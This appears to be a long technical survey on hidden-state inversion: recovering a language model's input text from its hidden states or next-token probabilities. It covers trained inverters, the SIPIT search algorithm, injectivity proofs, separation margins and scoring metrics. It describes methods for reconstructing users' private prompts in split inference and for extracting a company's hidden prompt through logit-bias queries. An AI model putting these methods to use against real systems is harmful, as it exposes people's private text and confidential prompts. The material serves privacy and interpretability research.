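# How model size, instruction tuning and fine-tuning affect the recovery of text from hidden states

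## Recovering text from a language model's hidden states

Hidden-state inversion means recovering a language model's input text from its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing that text. Each vector is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that people can't read as language. Other programs can turn these vectors back into text, sometimes word for word. This matters for privacy because some systems transmit or store hidden states instead of the text. It also matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent.

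It is hard to establish whether larger models, or models trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, make text easier or harder to recover. A recovery score depends on both the hidden states and the tool that reads them, so a difference in scores between two models may not come from the hidden states alone.

### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "Write a short letter to Maria Keller about the unpaid rent", into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In this example, each of the eleven words counts as one token, though real tokenizers often split surnames. Every token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, and about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3.1.

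*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) writes out the arithmetic that follows. Each token becomes a vector with a 1 at its place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives a much shorter one, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. The eleven short vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between positions, and a small neural network transforms the result. GPT-2 and Llama are decoder-only models, in which attention runs only backwards, so the vector at "Maria" can contain information from "Write a short letter to" but not from anything that comes later.

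A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer, so this prompt yields 12 × 11 = 132 of them. The model predicts the next token directly from only the last-token state after the top layer, which here is the one at "rent". It normalises this state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

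### What an observer may hold

Experiments on inversion differ in how much information the observer has. At the high end, the observer has the hidden states of all positions at one layer. This happens in split inference, where a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the results to a server that runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) considers a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the user's text from what it receives. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) adds the case of retrieval systems that store hidden states of sensitive documents, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) mentions leaked caches.

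Recovering the prompt is much easier when the observer has the hidden state at every position, as Skapars and colleagues point out, because the observer can then recover the tokens one at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token. Once the observer has identified that token, the second hidden state depends on only one unknown, the second token, and so on. For an eleven-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about 553,000 trials, while there are about 5 × 10^51 possible prompts of that length.

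A stricter setting provides only the last-token state. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) works from this single vector. The target model, whose hidden state is being inverted, has learned to compute the vector to predict the next token and doesn't have to preserve the prompt's wording in it. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, so exact recovery is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for this setting to future work.

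Finally, the observer may see no hidden states at all, only next-token probabilities. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced this version of the task in *Language Model Inversion*, where the aim is to recover a company's hidden prompt. They consider several levels of access, from the full distribution over the vocabulary down to text output only. Text output can be enough to reconstruct the full distribution if the customer can add a bias to the logit of a chosen token, as some commercial interfaces allow. The smallest bias that makes the token the model's top choice shows the gap between its logit and that of the original top choice, and the customer can repeat the search for each token.

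### Trained inverters and search

A trained inverter is a second model that learns the reverse mapping from examples. Morris and colleagues ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama 2 and trained T5-base, a text-to-text model with 222 million parameters, to produce each prompt from its vector of 32,000 probabilities. To fit the vector into T5, they cut it into 42 pieces, each replacing a word in T5's input. Zhao and colleagues instead train a small adapter that converts a last-token state into a few vectors resembling token embeddings, from which an ordinary language model writes out the text. Once trained, an inverter takes little compute to run, and it does not need the target model's weights. But because inverters are themselves language models, they fill in plausible text when their input contains too little information to recover the original. For example, when Morris and colleagues tested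 a prompt about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, published in 1937, their inverter returned a question of the same form about *The Catcher in the Rye*, with that novel's publication year.

Search-based inversion needs no training. It proposes an input, runs it through the target model, and compares the resulting hidden states with the observed ones. SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, does this token by token and uses gradients, which show how to change the input to reduce the mismatch, to decide which candidates to try first. Słowikowski and Majewski first optimise a vector that need not correspond to any token, then look for the nearest real token. When the observer has only the logits at the end of the prompt, the search has to adjust all the tokens together. Skapars and colleagues address this harder problem. All these methods need the target model's weights and fresh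 computation for every input. However, their results can be checked by measuring the remaining mismatch. In the experiments of Słowikowski and Majewski, the accumulated mismatch was around ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong reconstruction than for a correct one. The strongest attack in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) is a hybrid that uses a learned decoder to shortlist tokens and a search to choose among them.

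### Scoring a reconstruction

Suppose an inverter returns the example prompt with one error, "Maria Jensen" for "Maria Keller".

Exact match, the share of inputs recovered without any error, counts this reconstruction as a failure. Token F1 gives partial credit. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the harmonic mean of precision (the proportion of recovered tokens that occur in the true prompt) and recall (the proportion of true tokens that occur in the recovered prompt). Both are 10/11 here, so token F1 is 90.9 percent. BLEU, a machine translation metric, also accounts for word order. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the reconstruction's single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four that appear in the original, lowered if the reconstruction is too short. The shares here are 10/11,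 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, which gives a BLEU of 70.2 out of 100.

| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short letter to Maria Jensen about the unpaid rent | no | 90.9 | 70.2 |
| Write a unpaid letter to Maria Keller about the short rent | no | 100 | 56.2 |

The second row, with two words exchanged, shows that the scores can rank reconstructions differently. BLEU rates the first reconstruction higher, but the second is worse for Maria Keller's privacy because it reveals her surname, which the first conceals. Real outputs can also score well despite getting key facts wrong. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an older inverter, Vec2Text, turned a passage about the 37th Academy Awards into one about the 59th, with eight films in place of 18. The result scored a token F1 of 0.91 and a BLEU of 0.76, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact match has the opposite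 fault, since it scores a reconstruction of a long prompt with one wrong token the same as complete nonsense.

### Why probabilities can stand in for the final hidden state

Many comparisons between models use next-token probabilities. Nazir and colleagues prove that the full set of these probabilities determines the final hidden state up to a linear map, given a condition on the unembedding matrix. Their proof treats probability distributions as a vector space, but the result also follows from ordinary algebra.

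Let h be the final hidden state, a vector of D numbers, and let w_i be the row of the unembedding matrix for token i. The logit of token i is the dot product w_i · h.

1. Softmax gives token i the probability p_i = exp(w_i · h) / S, where S is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. In logarithms, log p_i = w_i · h − log S.
2. The term log S is the same for every token. Pick any token r as a reference and subtract: log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h. The unknown S has gone.
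3. Do this for D tokens other than r. Stack the D differences on the left into a vector z and the D row differences on the right into a square matrix A. Now z = Ah.
4. If A has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, then A has an inverse and h = A⁻¹z.

The model computes the probabilities from h, so h also determines the probabilities. An observer with the unembedding matrix can calculate h directly from the probabilities. An observer without it can still obtain z, which is h after an unknown linear transformation. This transformation is the same for every prompt, so a trained inverter can learn to work with z. Nazir and colleagues found that, from a single generation step, an inverter given the compressed vector did about as well on Llama 2 as one given all 32,000 probabilities, and somewhat better on Llama 2 Chat.

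A must have full rank because otherwise some changes to h leave z unchanged. If A is close to losing full rank, inverting it magnifies small rounding errors. Nazir and colleagues suspect that using the first D tokens in the vocabulary causes this problem, so they choose D + 100 tokens at random.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, provide good evidence on whether there are enough independent rows. They collected logits for many random prompts and counted the independent directions among them. The count matched the full width of the hidden state in LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192), and subtracting a reference token can remove at most one direction. GPT-2 Small was the exception, with 757 of 768 directions, but this shortfall may not mean that information is lost. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reproduced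 it in a toy model by confining the hidden states to fewer dimensions, and no information can be lost along a direction that no hidden state uses.

So an experiment on full next-token probabilities counts as evidence about the last-token state at the top of the model. Several things fall outside that equivalence:

- A list of the five most likely tokens is not enough, because the argument needs D + 1 probabilities, or 4,097 for LLaMA 7B.
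- The h in the proof is the vector after the last normalisation. As Khilar explains, this step forces every vector to a fixed length, so whatever the original length encoded does not reach the probabilities.
- Probabilities from several generation steps correspond to several final hidden states, and the later ones also reflect the model's own reply.
- Middle layers are a separate matter. The layers above them apply nonlinear steps and mix in other positions, and the proof covers none of that. Zhao and colleagues, who trained a separate adapter for each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, recovered text best from around layers 10 to 15, well below the top.

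### What further training changes

A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests with good responses. Preference training then uses judgements, usually from people, about which of two responses is better; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Safety tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, often using the same two techniques on different examples. "Instruction-tuned model" usually means a model that has been through all these stages, such as Llama 2 Chat, which Meta made from the base model Llama 2. Anyone with the weights can then make a derived model by fine-tuning on their own data or merging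 several models into one.

Instruction tuning and fine-tuning change a model's weights but normally leave its architecture alone. A base model and its chat version have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same width, so researchers can feed both the same tokens and compare the vectors directly. They usually can't do this with models of different sizes, because the hidden states differ in width.

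Morris and colleagues inverted the base and chat versions of Llama 2, obtaining BLEU scores of 59 and 52 respectively, and suggested that RLHF may have reduced the information in the probabilities. Alternatively, further training might keep all the information but rearrange it into a form that is harder for a given inverter to decode. One model's inverter may also have had better settings or longer training than the other's. Even the input may differ, since chat models usually receive the user's words inside a template of fixed markers. A difference in recovery scores between two models could therefore come from the hidden states, the inverter or the test.

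## When two inputs can be told apart: uniqueness and separation

No inverter can tell apart prompts that share a hidden state, so if instruction tuning made some prompts share one, that would be enough to explain a drop in recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that prompts almost never share a last-token state, whatever the size of the model. However, real fine-tuning doesn't meet all the conditions of their theorem. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum distance between two states, and that distance determines how much noise exact recovery can tolerate.

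### Why collisions have probability zero

A collision is a pair of different prompts with exactly the same last-token state. The theorem concerns decoder-only models with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Its proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state of prompt s, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

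The two prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0, so we need to find how many settings of the weights solve this equation.

The first premise is that every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near any point. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, as is any function made by adding, multiplying or composing them, or by dividing by one that is never zero. This includes attention, normalisation and the usual activation functions. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use analytic activations. The older ReLU function, which is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, is not analytic because it has a kink at zero.

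An analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. So h is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, one that takes up no volume. Suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, and one prompt has the state θ² and the other θ + 2. The two states are equal only at θ = −1 and θ = 2. If θ is drawn from a bell curve, the chance of getting exactly −1 or 2 is zero, so the states differ with probability 1, which is what "almost surely" means in the theorem.

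Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers, so that the last-token state is the final token's embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, different position vectors separate them. If they differ only at an earlier token, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to that token.

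The second premise is that the weights are initialised at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or uniform one. The starting weights then have zero probability of making any given pair of prompts collide. A finite set of prompts has finitely many pairs, so these probabilities add up to zero, and with probability one no pair collides at initialisation.

If the weights start with a density, they keep one through any finite number of gradient descent steps with step size between 0 and 1, so with probability 1 training does not move them into a colliding set. A step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. It preserves the density unless it flattens a region with volume onto a set with none, which it can do only where the determinant of I − ηH is zero, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The determinant is also analytic,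 so a single point where it is nonzero is enough to show that its zeros have no volume. With all weights at zero, it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive there for any step size between 0 and 1.

The proof's only requirements on model size are a hidden state at least four numbers wide and at least one attention head per layer. Under the theorem's conditions, different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states in both small and very large models, before and after fine-tuning.

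### Which kinds of fine-tuning the proof covers

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent on next-token prediction alone.

| Change to the weights | Does the published proof cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on next-token cross-entropy, including small batches | Yes | This is the case in the theorem |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step | No, but the argument extends | The loss is still analytic |
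| Direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones | No, but the argument extends | The loss is still analytic |
| Low-rank adapters, which add a product of two thin matrices to frozen weights | No, but the argument extends to plain gradient descent | The frozen weights keep their density |
| Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using its past gradients | No | Its formula has a kink where a gradient is zero |
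| Reinforcement learning with a clipped objective | No | Clipping introduces kinks |
| Merging several models | Not in general | It depends on how the models' weights are related |
| Rounding to 16, 8 or 4 bits | No | Rounded weights lie on a finite grid, which itself has measure zero |

The proof of the extensions needs one setting of the weights at which the determinant of I − ηH is nonzero. At any fixed setting, this determinant is the product of the factors 1 − ηλ, one for each eigenvalue λ of H, so it is zero only if the step size η equals 1/λ for one of them. For any analytic loss, all but finitely many step sizes therefore meet the requirement. An adapter's contribution starts at zero and varies analytically with the step size, so similar reasoning applies to adapters, again with isolated exceptions.

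Adam is the most important gap in the proof, because developers train nearly all large language models with it or a close relative. Słowikowski and Majewski write that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions, which is true of its activation function and position vectors but probably not of its training. The kink in Adam's update formula leaves the proof incomplete, but it doesn't create a way for collisions to arise. The set of parameters that produce collisions is just as thin for a model trained with Adam, and ordinary training objectives don't reward landing exactly on it. Merging is similar, in that averaging two independently initialised models preserves the density of the parameter distribution, but merging models fine-tuned from one base would need a separate argument.

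Position encoding is a more concrete problem. The proof assumes that the model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and most newer models use rotary encoding, which affects only how strongly positions attend to one another. With rotary encoding, a prompt consisting of a single token collides with a prompt consisting of the same token twice, whatever the model's weights, if nothing precedes the tokens. Both positions in the second prompt start with the same vector, and attention computes a weighted average, which is the same for identical vectors whatever the attention weights. Every layer therefore gives both positions the state that the token has on its own. A start-of-text marker, which Llama's tokenizer adds by default, removes this collision because it brings a different vector into the average. The theorem probably holds for rotary models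 with such a marker, but the published proof doesn't establish this.

Collisions are also easy to create deliberately. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden states. Fine-tuning could create such a collision by accident. Developers often add marker tokens for a chat format, and if two of them start with the same embedding and never occur in the training data, their embeddings stay identical.

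Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable. With 16-bit numbers, GPT-2 Small's last-token state holds 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits. Specifying one token out of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so at 787 tokens, within the 1,024 that GPT-2 accepts, there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose states are 4,096 numbers wide, the corresponding length is about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts about 128,000. Ordinary text carries fewer bits per token than random tokens, which raises these lengths but doesn't remove the limit. An observer who has the states at all positions avoids the limit, because each additional token adds another state.

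### The separation margin and noise

Two different states can still be too close to distinguish in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with a second theorem, for an observer who holds noisy hidden states at every position. Suppose the observer has already recovered the beginning of the prompt. Each token in the vocabulary would produce a hidden state at the next position, and the separation margin Δ is the smallest distance between any two of these states. If noise moves the true token's state by less than Δ/2, that state is the only one within Δ/2 of the observed state, since two states that close to the same point would be less than Δ apart.

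For example, suppose that hidden states had just two numbers and only three tokens could follow "Write a short letter to Maria Keller about the unpaid":

- "rent", with the state (0, 0)
- "bill", with the state (3, 4)
- "loan", with the state (6, 0)

The distances are 5 between "rent" and "bill", 5 between "bill" and "loan", and 6 between "rent" and "loan". So Δ is 5, and the theorem guarantees recovery for noise shorter than 2.5. Suppose the true token is "rent". If the noise is (1, 2), of length 2.24, the observed state is 2.83 from "bill" and "rent" is still the nearest. If the noise is (2, 2), of length 2.83, the observed state is only 2.24 from "bill", and the observer picks the wrong word. Noise of (−2, −2) is just as long but points away from both "bill" and "loan", so "rent" is still the nearest. Recovery can therefore succeed with noise longer than Δ/2, but the theorem no longer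 guarantees it.

### Measured distances

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in real models using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a mixed text collection. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion, and found no collision at any layer of any model they tested. These models came from ordinary training pipelines, so the result is evidence for cases that the proof leaves out.

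They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. Comparing each prompt's continuations with one another gives about 343 billion pairs in total for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 262,000. The paper gives the same figure for GPT-2 Small, but with GPT-2's vocabulary the count comes to about 13 billion. They found no collisions here either.

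The smallest distances between any two of the 100,000 prompts were as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | full precision | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 3.8 billion | full precision | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7 billion | full precision | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
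| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | full precision | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 4-bit | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 4-bit | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances are not normalised, so it would be a mistake to rank the models by them. If one model's hidden states were ten times as long as another's and otherwise the same, its distances would be ten times as large, but so would its rounding errors. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, which could account for much of the growth in distance from the first layer to the last. Width also affects the distances, because each one adds up differences over all the numbers in a state.

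The 4-bit weights are another complication. Nikolaou and colleagues measured three of the models at several precisions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits increased the smallest last-layer distance by a factor of 1.5 for Mistral, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 for Phi-4-mini, and rounding to 8 bits increased it by a factor of 2.4 to 5.2. Coarser weights are unlikely to preserve more of the prompt, so a larger distance doesn't by itself indicate better recovery.

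The full-precision values are also uncertain. The March 2026 revision still gives two last-layer figures for each of these three models:

| Model | In the comparison of models | In the comparison of precisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1.274 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 9.020 | 8.780 |

The value 1.274 is listed for Mistral in one column and for Llama in the other, which looks like a copying error, though an example in the appendix supports it for Llama. Depending on which Llama figure is right, the distance in the 70B model is 6.4 or 3.1 times that in the 8B model. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, because only the larger model had 4-bit weights. With both at 4 bits, the distance is 3.975 in the 70B model and 2.281 in the 8B model, a ratio of 1.7. Doubling the width could account for a factor of 1.4 if the difference in each coordinate stayed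 the same. In the Phi family at 4 bits, the larger model has the smaller distance, with 8.759 for Phi-4 and 18.368 for the much smaller Phi-4-mini. Nikolaou and colleagues report that distances grow with size from Gemma 3 1B to 4B to 12B, but those distances are also unnormalised. Overall, the results show no consistent effect of size. They also can't show the effect of instruction tuning, because no model appears in both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

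In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, the pairs of prompts that came closest to colliding were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end, so confusing them would lose almost no information. In a more demanding test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the model always predicted "dog". The smallest last-layer distance between any two of these prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was 6.227, so the last-token state still depended on the earlier passage even though the prediction didn't.

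The margin Δ from the noise theorem compares possible next tokens after the same beginning, so none of these figures measures it. The closest measurement is for GPT-2 Small, with 100 prompts and 1,000 possible next tokens each. The smallest distance averaged 1.85 after the first layer, which would allow noise of length 0.93, and 4.64 after the twelfth, which would allow 2.32. With all 50,257 tokens, the margins would be the same or smaller.

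### Recovering the prompt by search

SIPIT, the search algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the margin directly. At each position it works as follows:

1. Put an adjustable vector in the place of the unknown token's embedding, after the tokens already recovered.
2. Run the model and measure the distance between the resulting hidden state and the observed one.
3. Use the gradient of that distance to adjust the vector.
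4. Find the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector, and run the model with that token.
5. If the hidden state now matches the observed one within a small tolerance, accept the token and go on to the next position. Otherwise, rule the token out and return to step 2.

In the worst case, SIPIT tries every token in the vocabulary, but it still finds the right one as long as the noise and the tolerance are below half the margin. The margin isn't known in advance, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token matches.

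On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. In a separate test with 100-token prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt, taking 107 seconds for random strings of tokens, 129 seconds for Wikipedia passages and 146 seconds for text of the type GPT-2 was trained on. A trained inverter would probably do worse on random strings, because it relies on what text usually looks like.

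SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, taking an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 for Llama. It tried about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per position for both models, but Llama's vocabulary is four times as large, so the longer time doesn't show that prompts are harder to recover from Llama's hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues present this experiment as a test of robustness to noise, but their description doesn't make clear whether the search used the same 4-bit weights that produced the hidden states. If it did, the rounding errors were the same on both sides and there was no noise to overcome. Matching those states with a full-precision model would test robustness.

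Słowikowski and Majewski try real tokens only once they have finished optimising the vector at a position. They allow up to K steps for this and stop early if the mismatch becomes small enough. Then they take the C tokens with the nearest embeddings, run the model with each in turn and accept the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, they accept the nearest token anyway, and a mistake at this point also spoils the search at later positions, which depends on the tokens already chosen. Their results for GPT-2 Small, on ten-token prompts from the web collection C4, show how much the settings matter:

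| Search | Steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, fast setting | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Continuous, baseline setting | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Continuous, high-accuracy setting | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |
| SIPIT | not applicable | not applicable | 100% |

With the list kept at 2,000 candidates, more steps raised exact match to about 84 percent, and the larger candidate list accounts for the rest of the increase. Common words such as "the" and "of" caused most of the failures, because their embeddings lie in a crowded part of the embedding space. SIPIT was also faster on the same kind of prompt, at 0.65 seconds per token against 17.8 for the baseline setting. The model and the source of the prompts were the same throughout, so the gap between 35 and 100 percent comes from the search. If the four rows had come from four different models, readers could easily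 have concluded, wrongly, that prompts are harder to recover from some models than from others.

Token-by-token search is slow for long prompts. At SIPIT's speed on the 4-bit Llama model, a prompt of 4,112 tokens would take more than two and a half days. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) search for all the tokens at once instead in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They first tried an existing approach that gives every vocabulary token a score at every position, feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings, and adjusts the scores until the hidden states match. Llama 3 needs more than 120,000 scores per position. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search got stuck at deeper layers, and even from the first layer the recovered text shared no tokens with the prompt.

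Dong and colleagues' own methods split the problem into two phases. The first looks for input embeddings that reproduce the observed hidden states, without requiring them to belong to real tokens. The second replaces each embedding with the token whose embedding is closest to it in direction. For shallow layers, the first phase can adjust the embeddings directly, with a penalty that keeps them statistically similar to real ones. Without it, the optimised vectors grew longer than real embeddings and led to the wrong tokens.

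This direct method fails at deep layers because the gradients become extremely large. For these layers, Dong and colleagues use Token Basis Selection, which writes each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of base vectors and optimises only the coefficients. A 4,096-dimensional space needs at most 4,096 base vectors, so the search adjusts far fewer numbers than it would with one score per vocabulary token and is less likely to get stuck. The method recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 86.9. They also attacked a 70-billion-parameter model and models derived from known ones. Unlike SIPIT, Token Basis Selection does not guarantee exact recovery.

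Dong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty at deep layers to features being lost as the input passes through the model, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. Deeper states may well hold the prompt in a form that is harder to extract. The first search failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but that is poor evidence that the information was lost, because Token Basis Selection later recovered most of a very long prompt from the middle of the same model.

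## What the inverter contributes, and how to separate it from the representation

A poor reconstruction can mean that the hidden state has lost the wording of the prompt, or only that the inverter can't recover it. In theory, the inverter's expected loss splits exactly into one part for each possibility.

### Splitting the loss

Let X be a prompt drawn from a collection of texts, and h the hidden state that the target model computes from it. An inverter gives every possible text x a probability q(x | h). The inverter is trained to minimise its expected loss in bits, L = E[−log₂ q(X | h)], which is small when it gives the true prompt a high probability. Let p(x | h) be the correct probability of x given h, which only an ideal inverter would output.

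1. For any prompt, −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q).
2. The average of −log₂ p over all prompts is the conditional entropy H(X | h). This is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains for someone who knows the state and has unlimited computing power.
3. The average of log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the inverter's probabilities are exactly right.

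So L = H(X | h) + the inverter's own error.

Suppose there are four equally likely prompts. Model A gives each prompt its own state, but its inverter is poor and assigns a probability of only 0.71 to the right one, so the loss is −log₂ 0.71, or about 0.5 bits. Model B gives two of the prompts the same state and has the best possible inverter. The loss is 1 bit for the two prompts that share a state, because the inverter can only assign each a probability of 0.5, and zero for the other two, so the average is also 0.5 bits. A better inverter could reduce A's loss to zero, but no inverter could reduce B's.

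Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model is injective for almost all weights. If a model is injective and its arithmetic is exact, the state determines the prompt, so H(X | h) is zero and the whole loss is the inverter's error. A difference in loss between two such models then means that the text was easier to extract from one of them or that one inverter was better trained, not that one model discarded more of the prompt. Rounding weakens this conclusion for very long prompts, where collisions become unavoidable, but most of the experiments below use texts of at most 64 tokens.

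### Information that an inverter can use

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is no help in comparing injective models. It equals H(X) − H(X | h), which is H(X) for all of them, whatever their size or training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that depends on who is reading. Let V be a family of inverters, such as all networks of a certain design. Write H_V(X | h) for the lowest expected loss that any member of V can reach with the state, and H_V(X | ∅) for the lowest it can reach without one. The usable information is the difference:

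I_V(h → X) = H_V(X | ∅) − H_V(X | h)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's measure again. With a restricted family, the inverter's own error falls into two parts, so the loss has three:

| Part of the loss | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| H(X \| h) | Information missing from the state | Nothing on the inverter's side |
| H_V(X \| h) − H(X \| h) | Information that no inverter in the family can extract | A larger or better-suited family |
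| L − H_V(X \| h) | Information that this training run failed to extract | More data, longer training, better settings |

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message carries the same Shannon information about the sender's plans as its plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information.

The rearrangement needn't be as drastic as encryption. Suppose a collection of prompts varies in only two ways: the letter is either to Maria Keller or to someone else, and the rent is either unpaid or paid. All four combinations are equally common. One model's hidden state has a number for each fact. In another model, the second number records instead whether exactly one of the two facts holds:

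| Prompt | State in model 1 | State in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller, unpaid | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Maria Keller, paid | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Someone else, unpaid | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Someone else, paid | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both models are injective. Let V be logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. In model 1, it can predict whether the rent is unpaid with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information about the rent is 1 bit. In model 2, the rent is unpaid when the two numbers differ, which no weighted sum can express. Logistic regression can do no better than predict 50 percent every time, so the usable information is zero. A network with one small hidden layer extracts the full bit from both models.

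Instruction tuning could turn a model like model 1 into one like model 2, or the reverse. An inverter of limited power would then recover much more or much less text, even though the hidden states had neither gained nor lost information.

### The earlier dispute about probes

Interpretability researchers debated the same problem several years earlier in a simpler setting. A probe is a classifier that uses a word's hidden state to predict a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. Researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, objected that if the states preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents.

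Their remedy was the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results for part-of-speech tagging were as follows:

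| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly anything. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

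*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures effort directly. In its setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With the paper's online code, Alice first sends a small block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the states make the labels easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total message is short. The expected total can't fall below the conditional entropy of the labels given the states, the same floor as in the loss split. The bits above that floor come from the probe having to learn to predict the labels.

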